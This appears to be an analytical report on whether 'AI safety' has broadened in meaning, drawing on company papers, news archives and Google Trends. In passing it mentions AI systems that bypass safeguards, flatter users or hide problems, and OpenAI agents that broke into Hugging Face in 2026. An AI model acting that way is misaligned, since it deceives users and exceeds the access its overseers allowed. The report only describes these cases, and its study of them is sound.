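Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities. They attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to an "ideology" of existential risk. Their count can't establish that ideology played a part, because their alignment category includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which covers ordinary product improvement as well as work on preventing catastrophe.

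### How much of it concerns deployed systems?

Strauss and colleagues report that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-risk areas of deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The company figure is 67 of 1,527 papers, after adjusting for the share of each paper's authors who worked at the companies.

The 4% is a share of all 1,527 company papers on generative AI, of which only 255 are about safety and reliability. Not all of the 67 papers are safety research. For example, Strauss and colleagues classified 26% of the medical papers and 55% of those on accuracy as safety research. If these percentages hold for companies and universities alike, about 32 of the 67 were safety research, or about 12% of the 255.

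The keyword search also makes the figure uncertain. The medical terms Strauss and colleagues list are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper that mentions only doctors and patients. It could also count a paper that contains "financial" but doesn't study a product that anyone uses.

The safety label seems unreliable here too. Strauss and colleagues' definition includes persuasiveness and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user), yet only 38% of the papers that matched their keywords for such behaviour received the safety label. Some of the others may have been about making text more persuasive, but the paper gives no error rate that would show how many were mislabelled.

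### Where the two lists overlap

The two lists overlap partly because Strauss and colleagues reused Delaney and colleagues' data on Anthropic and OpenAI. A paper from either company on finding the concept of deception inside a language model would probably appear on both. A study of racial bias in a chatbot's answers or of ways to keep its training data private would normally appear only on the broader list.

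However, the broader list does not contain everything in the narrower one. For Google DeepMind, Strauss and colleagues relied on OpenAlex and kept only papers with terms such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They would miss a theoretical paper on why trained agents might seek power if its title and abstract used none of these terms, but Delaney and colleagues could include it.

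The studies also credit joint work differently. If a university student leads a paper with nine co-authors, one of them from OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with a tenth of the paper. Delaney and colleagues leave the paper out unless OpenAI put it on its website. The studies' Google figures cover different groups too, because Delaney and colleagues exclude Google Brain's work from before it merged with DeepMind in 2023.

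### Is safety's share rising or falling at each company?

A blog post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), attempts to compare safety research with total output at the three companies covered by *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which doesn't make that comparison. Its author collected the titles and dates of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author then used Google's language model Gemini to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Items counted as safety if that probability rounded to 1, and the author fitted a separate trend for each company.

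Safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. Google DeepMind had the lowest share, although *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that the company's staff co-authored more conference safety papers than staff at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

The author acknowledges that the fall at Anthropic may have occurred because the company started to write more about products such as Claude Code, its programming assistant, and not because it did less safety research. The trend for OpenAI is based on about six posts a year, so a few titles can change it noticeably.

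A paper's title often doesn't show its purpose. OpenAI's "Aligning language models to follow instructions" describes work that could count as safety, capabilities or both. "Weak-to-strong generalization" tests whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, but the title doesn't make this clear. The post gives no definition of safety, so Gemini may have had to use its own.

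The indexes are also incomplete and hard to compare. Google DeepMind's index lists research papers, while the other two sources are company blogs. The 59 OpenAI posts are a small part of what the company has published. *Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website and identified 180 papers and reports. The tag "ethics and safety" was on 52 of the research articles in July 2025, almost as many as all the OpenAI posts in the index.

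*How much of AI labs research is safety*, a cross-post of the blog post, acknowledges these problems. It calls the result an accurate measurement of something whose connection to the real question is doubtful.

### What companies mean by safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how companies write about safety for the public. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for pages containing "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" or "mitigation". They took the top 25 results for each company and screened them for relevance. The final 75 documents, all collected by July 2025, were 38 updates, 28 perspective pieces and nine help or research pages.

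They used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that looks for ways language supports power and authority. De drafted a set of codes, or labels for passages, and refined them with Lima. Both coded five documents per company, revised the codes and repeated the process. De then coded the whole set. They describe the results as interpretive and report no measure of agreement between the two coders.

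They found three main themes:

- **Responsibility.** The companies present safety as a duty that they share with users, governments and civil society, but rarely make clear who will answer for actual harm.
- **Governance.** Safety involves internal committees and policies, along with limited regulation. Anthropic, for example, wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible".
- **Risk management.** Safety is a continuing process of testing models, releasing them gradually and correcting problems as they appear.

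The passages on risk mix the narrow and broad senses. Google warned that AI could amplify bias and spread misinformation, and that a system might notice a conflict between its goals and its instructions and deliberately bypass its safeguards. Anthropic discussed models that flatter their users, as well as terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. One Google document describes a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet, much like the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

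De and colleagues' study is limited evidence about the term itself, because their search could include pages that contained "trust" or "responsibility" but never mentioned safety. Their examples include OpenAI's promise not to train models on business customers' data by default, which OpenAI might regard as privacy rather than safety. They also didn't count how often each sense occurred or compare documents from different years, so their study cannot show that the term has been diluted.

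Wilfley and colleagues tracked OpenAI's wording from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024, "safe", "safely" and "safety" occurred 687 times on its website, while "ethics" and related words occurred seven times. They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a framing of safety and alignment. But "ethics" and related words never occurred more than seven times in a year, so "safety" can hardly have replaced a word that OpenAI used often. The counts are also not adjusted for how much text OpenAI published each year.

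The changes in the phrases around "safety" are more informative. Early articles used expressions such as "concrete safety problem". By 2023 and 2024, "safety" often appeared with risk and governance, including in the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and by mid-2025 it was often in phrases such as "safety testing". This looks like a shift from research problems to company procedures. It doesn't show whether the narrow sense became more or less common, because a company can test for bias as well as for dangerous knowledge of biology.

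Other evidence suggests that companies have long included present harms in safety. *Brainrot* reports that discrimination and hate speech have been a primary safety concern in generative AI development from the beginning. It also cites a survey by Chalkidis, who found that the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude organise their alignment work around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. None of these aims is specifically about catastrophe.

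### Why company publications are a biased sample

Companies have several reasons to keep safety research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Robustness research, which studies defences against attack, could help attackers, so companies are especially likely to keep it private. Interpretability research is less likely to help them. The 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers may therefore reflect what companies are willing to publish as much as what they study.

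Companies hold the records of how people use their deployed products. Strauss and colleagues argue that these records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that no company wants to advertise. Such findings could also expose a company to lawsuits. We therefore can't tell from the low number of published papers on deployed products whether companies neglect these harms or study them privately.

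Like the conference counts, both studies probably miss much of what companies publish in their own reports. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers.

Publication habits can also change over time. Strauss and colleagues found that output fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a report by Heikkilä and Morris that the company might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have the same motive. Delays in adding recent papers to the database may explain part of the fall.

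Companies also choose what to call the work they release. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, as Delaney and colleagues note, which gives companies a reason to use the word broadly. They could reasonably describe much of the work on human feedback as either safety work or product work.

Companies can change an article's tag years after publishing it. Wilfley and colleagues checked archived copies of OpenAI's website and found that the 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" originally had the tag "safety and alignment". It now has only the tag "safety". Anyone who counts OpenAI's articles by tag could get a different history depending on when they downloaded the page.

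## What do news archives show?

Some researchers have used news archives to count how often a phrase appears, and others have sorted articles by the kind of harm they describe. The counts show that "AI safety" spread quickly in the press in 2022 and 2023. The sorting shows that journalists wrote far more about jobs, deception, discrimination and privacy than about human extinction. We cannot tell from these results whether the phrase changed its meaning, because the researchers who counted it did not record what it meant, and those who sorted articles did not check whether the phrase appeared.

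### Counting a phrase

The NOW (News on the Web) corpus holds text from online newspapers and magazines since 2010. Everypixel, a company that sells AI image services, used it to track AI vocabulary over ten years. MarketingProfs, a site for marketers, reported Everypixel's finding that media use of "AI safety" and "responsible AI" had spiked since 2022, and attributed the spike to the release of ChatGPT in November of that year.

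The newsletter Ben's Bites links to a glossary that appears to be the analysis itself. The glossary gives a different reason, which is that realistic pictures from image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney raised security concerns. Its publisher is an image company, which may have influenced this explanation. Neither explanation is based on reading the articles that used the phrase.

Part of the rise may come from organisations and events with "AI safety" in their names. In May 2023 newspapers reported that the Center for AI Safety had published a short warning about extinction, signed by hundreds of executives and academics. Every article that named the organisation used the phrase, as did every article that named the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November.

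The glossary defines AI safety broadly, including bias, malfunction and misuse among the risks, but this is the company's own definition, not a finding about how newspapers used the term. The counts also seem to be raw mentions (more than 74,000 for "ChatGPT") rather than mentions per million words, even though the corpus keeps growing and had reached 18.8 billion words by the time of the analysis.

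A second count used "existential risk", a phrase that belongs more clearly to the narrow sense. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, Nerlich (2023) reports searching the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for the phrase together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. She dates the upturn to around 2017 in her text but to after 2018 in the caption to her graph.

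The search string as printed, 'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence', is ambiguous. It could match every article that mentions artificial intelligence, but that would have produced far more than 2,000 articles in 18 years, so Nexis must have returned only articles containing "existential risk".

An article can match this search without treating AI as an existential risk, so a count of the phrase includes denials and passing mentions as well as warnings. Some of the coverage Nerlich describes concerned a Cambridge research centre that studies climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology as well as AI. She also quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in June 2023 that AI "won't herald the death of humanity".

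Published counts of either phrase in the news seem to stop in 2023. Newer data exist, such as *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News (GDELT 2.0, 2022–2026)*, which draws on GDELT, a free database that monitors online news around the world. But that dataset covers how the news framed the governance of generative AI, not how often a phrase occurred. How the events of 2025 and 2026 affected the press's use of "AI safety" is therefore an open question, although someone could count the phrase in GDELT or a similar archive.

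### Sorting articles by the harm they describe

Journalists wrote about the dangers of AI long before "AI safety" was a common phrase. Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, tracking keywords and the tone of the articles. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), they found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare, and the overall tone stayed optimistic. Concern about losing control, which falls under the narrow sense of "AI safety", was therefore already growing in at least one newspaper around the time the term was, by Krueger's account, just catching on.

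Two more recent studies by the same team cover many more outlets. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Both studies cover January 2022 to October 2024 and began with a GDELT search for about 40 terms, which included "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition" but not "AI safety".

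The searches returned 1.2 million links for the 27-country study and 921,057 for the six-country study. The team removed unsuitable outlets and could not download many articles, often because of paywalls. This left the text of 42,853 articles for the first study and 31,252 for the second. The team then used the language model GPT-4o to select the articles that described an effect of AI and to write a one-sentence summary of each harm in them. The final sets contained 16,312 articles for the 27-country study and 12,385 for the six-country study.

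Finally, GPT-4o assigned each summary to a category. The table gives the share of articles with at least one harm in each category. An article can count in several categories. The overall shares for the six-country study are calculated from its figures for each country.

| 27 countries | Share | Six countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.1% |
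| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1% |
| Content safety | 8.3% | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19.1% |
| Existential | 7.2% | Misinformation | 19.0% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Privacy and security | 14.9% |
| – | – | Human-computer interaction | 9.3% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six in the 27-country study. It accounts for 7.2% of the articles that describe some harm and 2.8% of all the AI articles the team downloaded.

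Even 7.2% may be too high. In a test on 1,060 summaries that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o found 95% of the 38 existential ones, but a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential were not. It must therefore have used the label about 48 times, roughly a quarter too many. The instructions printed in the paper also mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, which is the definition of the ethics category. GPT-4o probably relied on the category's name instead, because it is unlikely to have found 95% of the existential summaries using that definition.

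The ranking also omits much of what the broad sense covers. Allaham and colleagues dropped "system and operational risks", which include malfunctions, security holes and physical danger, from the comparison because GPT-4o did badly on that category. It was the third largest category, with 6,766 of the 47,731 harms in the corpus, compared with 1,647 for existential risk. These labels are unreliable, since GPT-4o found only about half of the true cases in the test, but the gap between the two categories is wide.

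No category in either study matches the narrow sense. The 27-country study puts help with building biological weapons under content safety, together with hate speech and sexual images. The six-country study takes its categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of risks. The repository puts weapons under misuse, and its "AI system safety" category covers both systems that pursue their own goals and systems that are unreliable or hard to explain.

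When Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets, they noticed that the safety category covered two different concerns. Left-leaning outlets wrote about weak capabilities, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind. These are examples rather than counts, but the 27-country study shows a similar difference, with existential risk in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles. GPT-4o matched the human labels for the safety category perfectly in a test of 300 harms, but even accurate labels can't separate the two senses because the category includes both.

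The two studies probably share many articles, since they used the same source and months and almost the same search terms, and the six countries in one are among the 27 in the other. Yet one could report that either 19% or 7% of the coverage concerns safety, depending on which study's categories one used.

The results bear on Silva and Oduro's complaint that AI safety has moved attention from present harms to existential threats. Present harms dominate in this coverage, but the studies don't measure how much emphasis an article gives each harm. GPT-4o listed every harm it found, almost three per article on average, so one sentence about lost jobs counts as much as a whole feature on extinction. Neither study breaks its results down by year, so we can't tell from them whether existential risk was becoming more or less prominent.

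The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups media reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. It finds that over time some themes' share of coverage grew, some shrank, and others rose and fell. However, the themes describe kinds of incident and hazard, so an article can belong to any of them without using the term "AI safety".

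### Letting software find the topics

The studies by Allaham and colleagues sorted harms into categories that people had defined. Topic modelling works in the other direction: software groups articles with similar wording, and people then decide what each group is about. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, used it on 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. Their method had five steps:

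1. A language model turned each article into a long list of numbers, so that articles with similar meanings had similar numbers.
2. A second program shortened the lists while keeping similar articles close together.
3. A clustering program divided the articles into 100 groups. The researchers had tried every number from 2 to 300. The groups stopped becoming much tighter at around 50, but they chose 100 for finer detail.
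4. For each group, the software listed words that were common in it and rare in the others.
5. Two researchers independently read each group's word list and some of its articles, then gave it one of ten topics. Their agreement was high (0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa).

The topics included business, education, healthcare, and "regulation and security", but none was safety. An article about an extinction warning and one about a company banning ChatGPT to protect its secrets might both fall under regulation and security. Other researchers could have chosen 50 groups, or a separate topic for catastrophic risk, and reached different conclusions from the same articles.

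When software groups articles by topic, a group can also contain many articles that don't fit its label. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used an older form of topic modelling to look for news about AI risk, and kept 14 of the 18 topics it found. It kept one on data and cybersecurity even though only 11 of the 20 articles checked were about a risk from AI.

### What distorts a news count

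Many false matches come from ordinary words. When Xian and colleagues searched for PaLM, a Google language model, they also got articles about palms, so they required the company's name as well. In the stock-market study, an article matched because it contained "threat" and "artificial intelligence". But the threats were government actions against universities, and the article mentioned AI only in a remark by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about the beneficial use of AI.

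The event codes that GDELT automatically gives to articles can be odd. In May 2026, a news feed run by Flatnine showed the code "Occupy territory" on a story about the regulation of healthcare AI. This doesn't affect the two studies by Allaham and colleagues, which used GDELT only to find articles, but it would affect anyone who relied on the codes.

Newspapers often print the same agency report, and these copies can distort measures of how a term is used. Suppose that 100 newspapers each publish one article of their own containing "AI safety", and 40 of those articles use it in the narrow sense. All 100 then run the same report of an extinction warning, which also uses the narrow sense. The archive now holds 200 articles, 140 of them narrow, so a single text has raised the narrow share from 40% to 70%. Researchers should keep the copies if they are studying what readers saw, but count the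 report once if they are studying how journalists use the phrase.

Xian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing title, content and publisher. If all three had to match, a report published in two newspapers would have stayed in the archive twice. The archive also contained press releases from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company announcements. These two services supplied 3,076 of the 24,827 articles, or 12%, compared with 128 from *The New York Times*. A rise in mentions of "AI safety" in such an archive could therefore reflect more company publicity rather than more news reporting.

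Archives also add and lose outlets over time. If an archive takes on more technology sites, which use the phrase "AI safety" more often than most outlets do, the phrase will seem to spread, even if counts are divided by the total number of articles. A safer method is to follow the same outlets throughout, though paywalls can still leave gaps. Allaham and colleagues could download only 26% of the articles they wanted for the 27-country study and 17.5% for the six-country study.

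Finally, news coverage comes in bursts. Xian and colleagues found that coverage of language models spiked around major releases and policy debates. Nerlich ran her search nine days after the extinction warning of 30 May 2023, when the British press was covering the subject heavily. A trend that ends on such a date looks steeper than one that ends a few quiet months later. The mix of meanings may also shift, since a summit or an extinction warning could raise the narrow share for a few weeks without any lasting change in how journalists use the term.

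### Why neither method measures dilution

The studies of harms classify articles, most of which have no reason to contain the term "AI safety". These studies count a report on a mortgage algorithm that discriminates against applicants of colour whether or not it uses the phrase.

Phrase counts find the relevant articles but don't separate them by what "AI safety" means in each. Three headlines from 2026, chosen as examples rather than as a sample, would all be counted together. Flatnine's feed for 6 May listed a "Youth AI Safety Institute". Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents, had created the institute as a watchdog to make AI safer for children. The same feed listed a research paper titled "AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility", which sounds closer to the narrow sense. The site gentic.news, which collects AI news, reported that Anthropic had signed an "AI Safety"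 memorandum with the Australian government to collaborate on research.

A phrase count would add one for each. A reader could classify the first as broad and could probably classify the second after looking at the paper. The memorandum might cover either sense or both, and its headline doesn't show which. Allaham and colleagues' method wouldn't identify the sense either if the article described no harm from AI, because GPT-4o would have nothing to classify.

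## What do web search trends show?

Papers and news articles show how researchers and journalists use "AI safety", while web searches might show what interests everyone else. The usual source is Google Trends, a free tool that charts how often people search Google for a word or phrase. Its charts are easy to misread, and the one for "AI safety" includes an unexplained two-month jump in 2025.

### How Google makes the numbers

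Google Trends doesn't report the number of searches. Instead, Google takes a sample of searches and divides those for a given term by all searches in the same place and period. It then scales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100, as Google News Initiative's *Google Trends*, an online lesson, explains:

index = 100 × (term's share of searches in the period) / (highest share on the chart)

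An invented example shows what this does to a series:

| Month | Searches for "AI safety" | All searches | Share per million | Index on a chart ending in March | Index on a chart ending in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 10 million | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| February | 400 | 20 million | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| March | 800 | 20 million | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| April | 4,000 | 20 million | 200 | – | 100 |

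Between January and February, searches for "AI safety" double, but so do all searches, so the index stays at 50. In April, interest surges to a new peak. A chart downloaded after that peak shows January at 10 instead of 50 and March at 20 instead of 100, although the searches made in those months haven't changed.

Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* reports that searches are at an all-time high, mainly because of new AI features. If Google Trends includes these extra searches in its total, searches for "AI safety" must grow as fast as the total to keep the index steady.

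Google scales each chart to its own peak, so a value of 50 for "AI safety" on one chart and 50 for "AI ethics" on another can stand for very different numbers of searches. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) collected 20 terms separately to build an index of American attention to AI, so they had to standardise each series before combining them. Their terms include "AI ethics", "AI bias" and "AI regulation", but not "AI safety". Two terms can be compared directly if they are on the same chart, because Google then divides both by the same peak.

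Search data is also less reliable for rarely searched terms. Google shows a value of 0 for terms with very few searches, and the random noise it adds to protect privacy is most noticeable when there is little real interest. AAP, an Australian news agency, quoted a Dr Raubenheimer as saying that a sudden spike after a line of zeros is "probably not to be trusted".

Percentage growth from a low value also looks more precise than it is. *Global searches for 'AI transparency' surge 2,700% YoY* (Lazarev, 2025) bases its figure on a rise from 3 to 84 in the index. If Google rounded the starting value to a whole number, the unrounded value could have been between 2.5 and 3.5, and the true rise between about 2,300% and 3,300%, before allowing for noise.

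### Search terms and topics

Google Trends can chart either a search term or a "topic". Google's *Compare Trends search terms* explains that an unquoted term matches every search containing all its words, in any order. An unquoted chart for AI safety would therefore include searches for "AI cameras for road safety". Searches of publication databases produce similar false matches. With quotation marks, the chart includes only searches containing the exact phrase, such as "AI safety summit". Neither version includes synonyms or alternative spellings, so both would miss "AI alignment".

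A topic is a group of terms that share a concept in any language. Google (2013) introduced topic reports with the example of "rice", which can mean the food or Rice University. Google recommends using topics where possible because they allow for misspellings and different names for the same thing.

That advice suits someone measuring interest in a subject, but not someone tracking a phrase. Google decides which searches belong to a topic, so the topic can become more popular without anyone typing the phrase used as its label. The automatic grouping can also be wrong. In its methods note *Google Trends Data*, the OECD reports having to remove Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program, from the topics related to AI because of confusion over the abbreviation.

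### How much interest was there in AI alignment?

Comparing a subject with something familiar can give the index a scale. Stewart (2023) did this in *How popular is ChatGPT?* for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Over the previous ten years, worldwide searches on the topic of AI alignment had risen from the level of "digital scent technology" to about that of "colonization of the moon". They had roughly quadrupled in the last two of those years but were still rare.

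Searches about AI in general had roughly tripled in less than a year, from about as many as for dinosaurs to about as many as for birds. Searches about alignment may therefore have been growing no faster than interest in AI as a whole. Stewart judged the alignment graph by eye and couldn't tell whether the release of ChatGPT had affected those searches.

The comparison depends on searches for the other subject staying steady. Stewart also compared ChatGPT with the word game Wordle, but searches for Wordle had fallen to about a third of their spring 2022 level. ChatGPT would have looked much less popular compared with that earlier level.

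Stewart's chart covers a neighbouring topic but not "AI safety". Charting "AI safety" too could have shown whether searchers were switching from it to "AI alignment", as Krueger says researchers did.

### The jump in summer 2025

On 5 June 2025, the Google Trends indexes for "AI safety" and "AI risk" both rose sharply. They stayed high for 58 days, through 1 August, then fell back the next day to their earlier path of steady growth.

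One suggestion on an online forum was that searches rose because of a consultation by the European Commission's AI Office on rules for high-risk AI systems, which opened on 6 June. People who received an email about it may have searched for more information. But the searches rose a day before the consultation opened. Time zones can't explain the gap, because Google uses Coordinated Universal Time for charts covering 30 days or more, and Brussels is only two hours ahead of that in summer.

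The end date fits even less well, as one user pointed out. The consultation lasted six weeks, until 18 July, two weeks before the searches fell. It also seems unlikely that people who received emails would search heavily for eight weeks and then stop overnight.

American politics is another possible cause. A Cybernews study, reported by Allwork.Space (2025), found that American searches about AI law and regulation rose sharply from late May through June, when Texas and California were considering how to regulate AI. This overlaps with the start of the jump, but interest in political news doesn't usually disappear in a day. The study also used Google Trends, so it can't independently confirm that public interest grew. If a fault in the tool caused the jump, it could have affected both sets of data.

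A change in how Google collected or processed the data would fit the abrupt start and end better. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes such a case, in which unrelated search terms surged one October. The company, which sells search data, blamed Google's sampling or scaling because the spikes had the same shape and timing. This was a separate episode, so it shows only that such faults may happen.

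Automated searches could also start and stop abruptly. Google says that it filters out most of them but sometimes leaves them in to avoid revealing that it has detected them. A program that repeatedly searched for both phrases from June to August could have produced the pattern, but there is no evidence that one did. Google's random noise is a poor explanation because it should produce brief fluctuations, not a high level lasting 58 days.

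The cause is still unknown. A useful test would be to chart unrelated terms, such as "piano lessons", for the same months. If they rose and fell on the same days as the AI terms, the tool would almost certainly be at fault. If only the AI terms did, the cause could still be real interest or automated searches. Daily visits to Wikipedia's article on AI safety could then help to distinguish between these, because they come from a different source.

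The unexplained jump can distort any trend that includes it. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 would exaggerate growth, and comparing July 2025 with July 2026 could show a fall even if interest had kept growing. If the jump contained a chart's highest point, it would also lower every other value.

### What happened to searches in 2026?

There seems to be no published analysis of searches for "AI safety" in 2026, although the subject was often in the news that year. The available reports cover related terms. Portfolio.hu's *Egyre aggasztóbb hírek jönnek a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), produced in paid partnership with Google, found that Hungarian searches for "artificial intelligence" rose clearly in September. It said the rise was presumably due to the debate over safety after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

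Searches for other terms support this. Hungarian searches for Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also rose in September, while searches for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini showed no clear jump. If more people had simply started using chatbots, searches for the chatbots' names should have risen too. But the article didn't chart searches for the Hungarian phrase for "AI safety", so we can't tell from it whether people connected the news with that term.

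Searches for "super intelligence" tripled in the United States, according to *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026). This increase may not reflect interest in "AI safety" in the narrow sense, because Cawley describes the term as President Trump's new name for artificial intelligence in general. Someone who searches for it may only want to know why the president has renamed the technology, and may not be thinking about catastrophe.

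### Who searched, and why?

Google Trends shows where searches came from, but not who made them or why. Even the location can be wrong, since internet traffic often passes through other cities or countries, according to AAP's report. A rise in searches for "AI safety" could come from worried parents, students writing essays or people looking for jobs in the field. Google warns that a spike shows only that many people seem to be searching for a subject "for some unspecified reason".

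Search data don't show why people search for a term, but some reports give a reason. Allwork.Space presented searches such as "is AI legal" and "AI regulations" as signs of public anxiety, but a business owner could search for either while deciding whether to buy an AI product. Rafe and Das, by contrast, acknowledge that searches measure attention, not attitudes.

To check their index, Rafe and Das compared it with Pew Research Center surveys that asked Americans how much they had heard about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it was based on only three points in time. By the usual statistical test, three pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong about 60% of the time. The surveys therefore provide little evidence on whether the index tracks even general awareness of AI.

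The data also don't show what searchers meant by the term. Someone who types "AI safety" might be thinking of extinction or of a biased hiring program, and both searches look the same. Outside researchers can't examine what else the person typed, because Google doesn't release its raw search logs, as *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026) points out.

Many people now ask chatbots questions instead of using search engines. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, calls for privacy-protecting data on trends in how people use AI tools to find information. Without such data, a fall in searches for "AI safety" could mean that fewer people are interested or that more of them are asking ChatGPT. People curious about AI may be especially likely to switch, which would make this a bigger problem for "AI safety" than for most search terms.

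AI tools may also add searches that no person typed. Assertive Media, a search-marketing agency, noticed that the index for "seo" (search engine optimisation) rose sharply to a record in 2025 and 2026 after years of gradual change. It suspects AI tools are responsible, because they often split one question into many searches. Research it cites found an average of 9 to 11 per question. Google says it excludes the searches AI Mode makes internally, and the agency has no direct evidence that they reach the index. Searches by other companies' tools might be harder to detect.

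### Could related searches reveal the meaning?

Google Trends also lists related queries, which are weak evidence of what people mean by a term. According to Google News Initiative, the "Top" list shows what people most often searched for in the same session as the term. If people who search for "AI safety" also search for "superintelligence" or "human extinction", they probably mean it in the narrow sense. Searches for "is ChatGPT safe for children" or "AI bias in hiring" would suggest the broad sense.

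A researcher could save the "Top" list of related queries for each year and sort the entries by sense. Suppose seven of the top ten queries reflected the narrow sense in 2023 and only three did in 2026. That would be some evidence of dilution among searchers. The evidence would be stronger if the same shift appeared in several countries and persisted when no summit or major incident was in the news.

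The evidence would still be indirect. Two searches in one session may be unrelated, and a person interested in extinction may also look up bias. The ten most common queries could account for only a small fraction of sessions, and names such as "AI Safety Institute" don't indicate which sense of "AI safety" the searcher had in mind.

Google Trends also has a "Rising" list, which is less suitable because it ranks related queries by growth. A query that hardly anyone used before can top this list, and be labeled "Breakout" (growth of more than 5,000%), while accounting for very few searches.

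For its charts of AI topics, the OECD automatically drops the related topics whose meaning is furthest from the original subject. This helps remove errors like Adobe Illustrator, but in a study of "AI safety" it could also discard new and unexpected uses of the term.

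## Can these data show that the term has been diluted?

The published counts cannot show dilution, because none of them records both whether a document uses the term "AI safety" and what the term means there. Linguists and psychologists have methods for tracking changes in meaning, but no published study seems to have applied them to "AI safety". A fairly small study with human readers could measure whether the term's meaning has changed.

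### What would have to fall

Dilution is a fall in this fraction:

narrow share = uses of "AI safety" in the narrow sense / all uses of "AI safety"

Between two dates, the fraction changes as follows:

later narrow share / earlier narrow share = growth of narrow uses / growth of all uses

The term is diluted if narrow uses make up a smaller share of all uses, even if their number grows. In Azmi and colleagues' search, the records containing "AI safety" or "safe AI" rose from 45 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, or 4.4-fold. Nobody has sorted them by sense, but suppose that 27 of the 45 were narrow, a share of 60%. To keep that share, 119 of the 198 would have to be narrow. If only 81 were, narrow uses would have tripled in two years while their share fell to 41%. Random samples of the records from each year could show this dilution, but a count of narrow papers alone would not.

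### Did agent foundations "almost disappear"?

Silva and Oduro report that agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and write that it "almost disappeared". This looks like dilution at first, because agent foundations is among the most theoretical work in the field and has close ties to the early worry about superintelligent machines.

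The percentages refer to very different totals, 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Converting them back into papers gives another picture:

| Agent foundations | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | about 6 | about 8 |
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.04% |

There were 37 such papers over the six years, about 23 of them from 2021 to 2024. That is just under six a year, so output hardly changed. The topic lost about half its share of all accepted papers because the conferences nearly tripled in size, and almost all its share of safety papers because other safety research grew much faster. "Almost disappeared" is a fair description of its share of safety research, but not of the number of papers on it.

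The starting share is also uncertain. Silva and Oduro warn that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers, and 2020 is one of those years. If the model had assigned two of the six papers to another subdomain, the starting share would have been 12%, though the fall would still have been steep.

None of this is dilution, because Silva and Oduro applied the same narrow definition in every year. All 34 papers from 2020 and all 1,282 from 2025 meet it, so by their definition the narrow share is 100% in both years. The mix of topics within that definition changed. Someone who considers agent foundations central to the field may reasonably feel that the field has moved away from that work. But a paper on breaking a chatbot's safeguards, though more practical, still uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense.

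### Why neither kind of count detects a change in meaning

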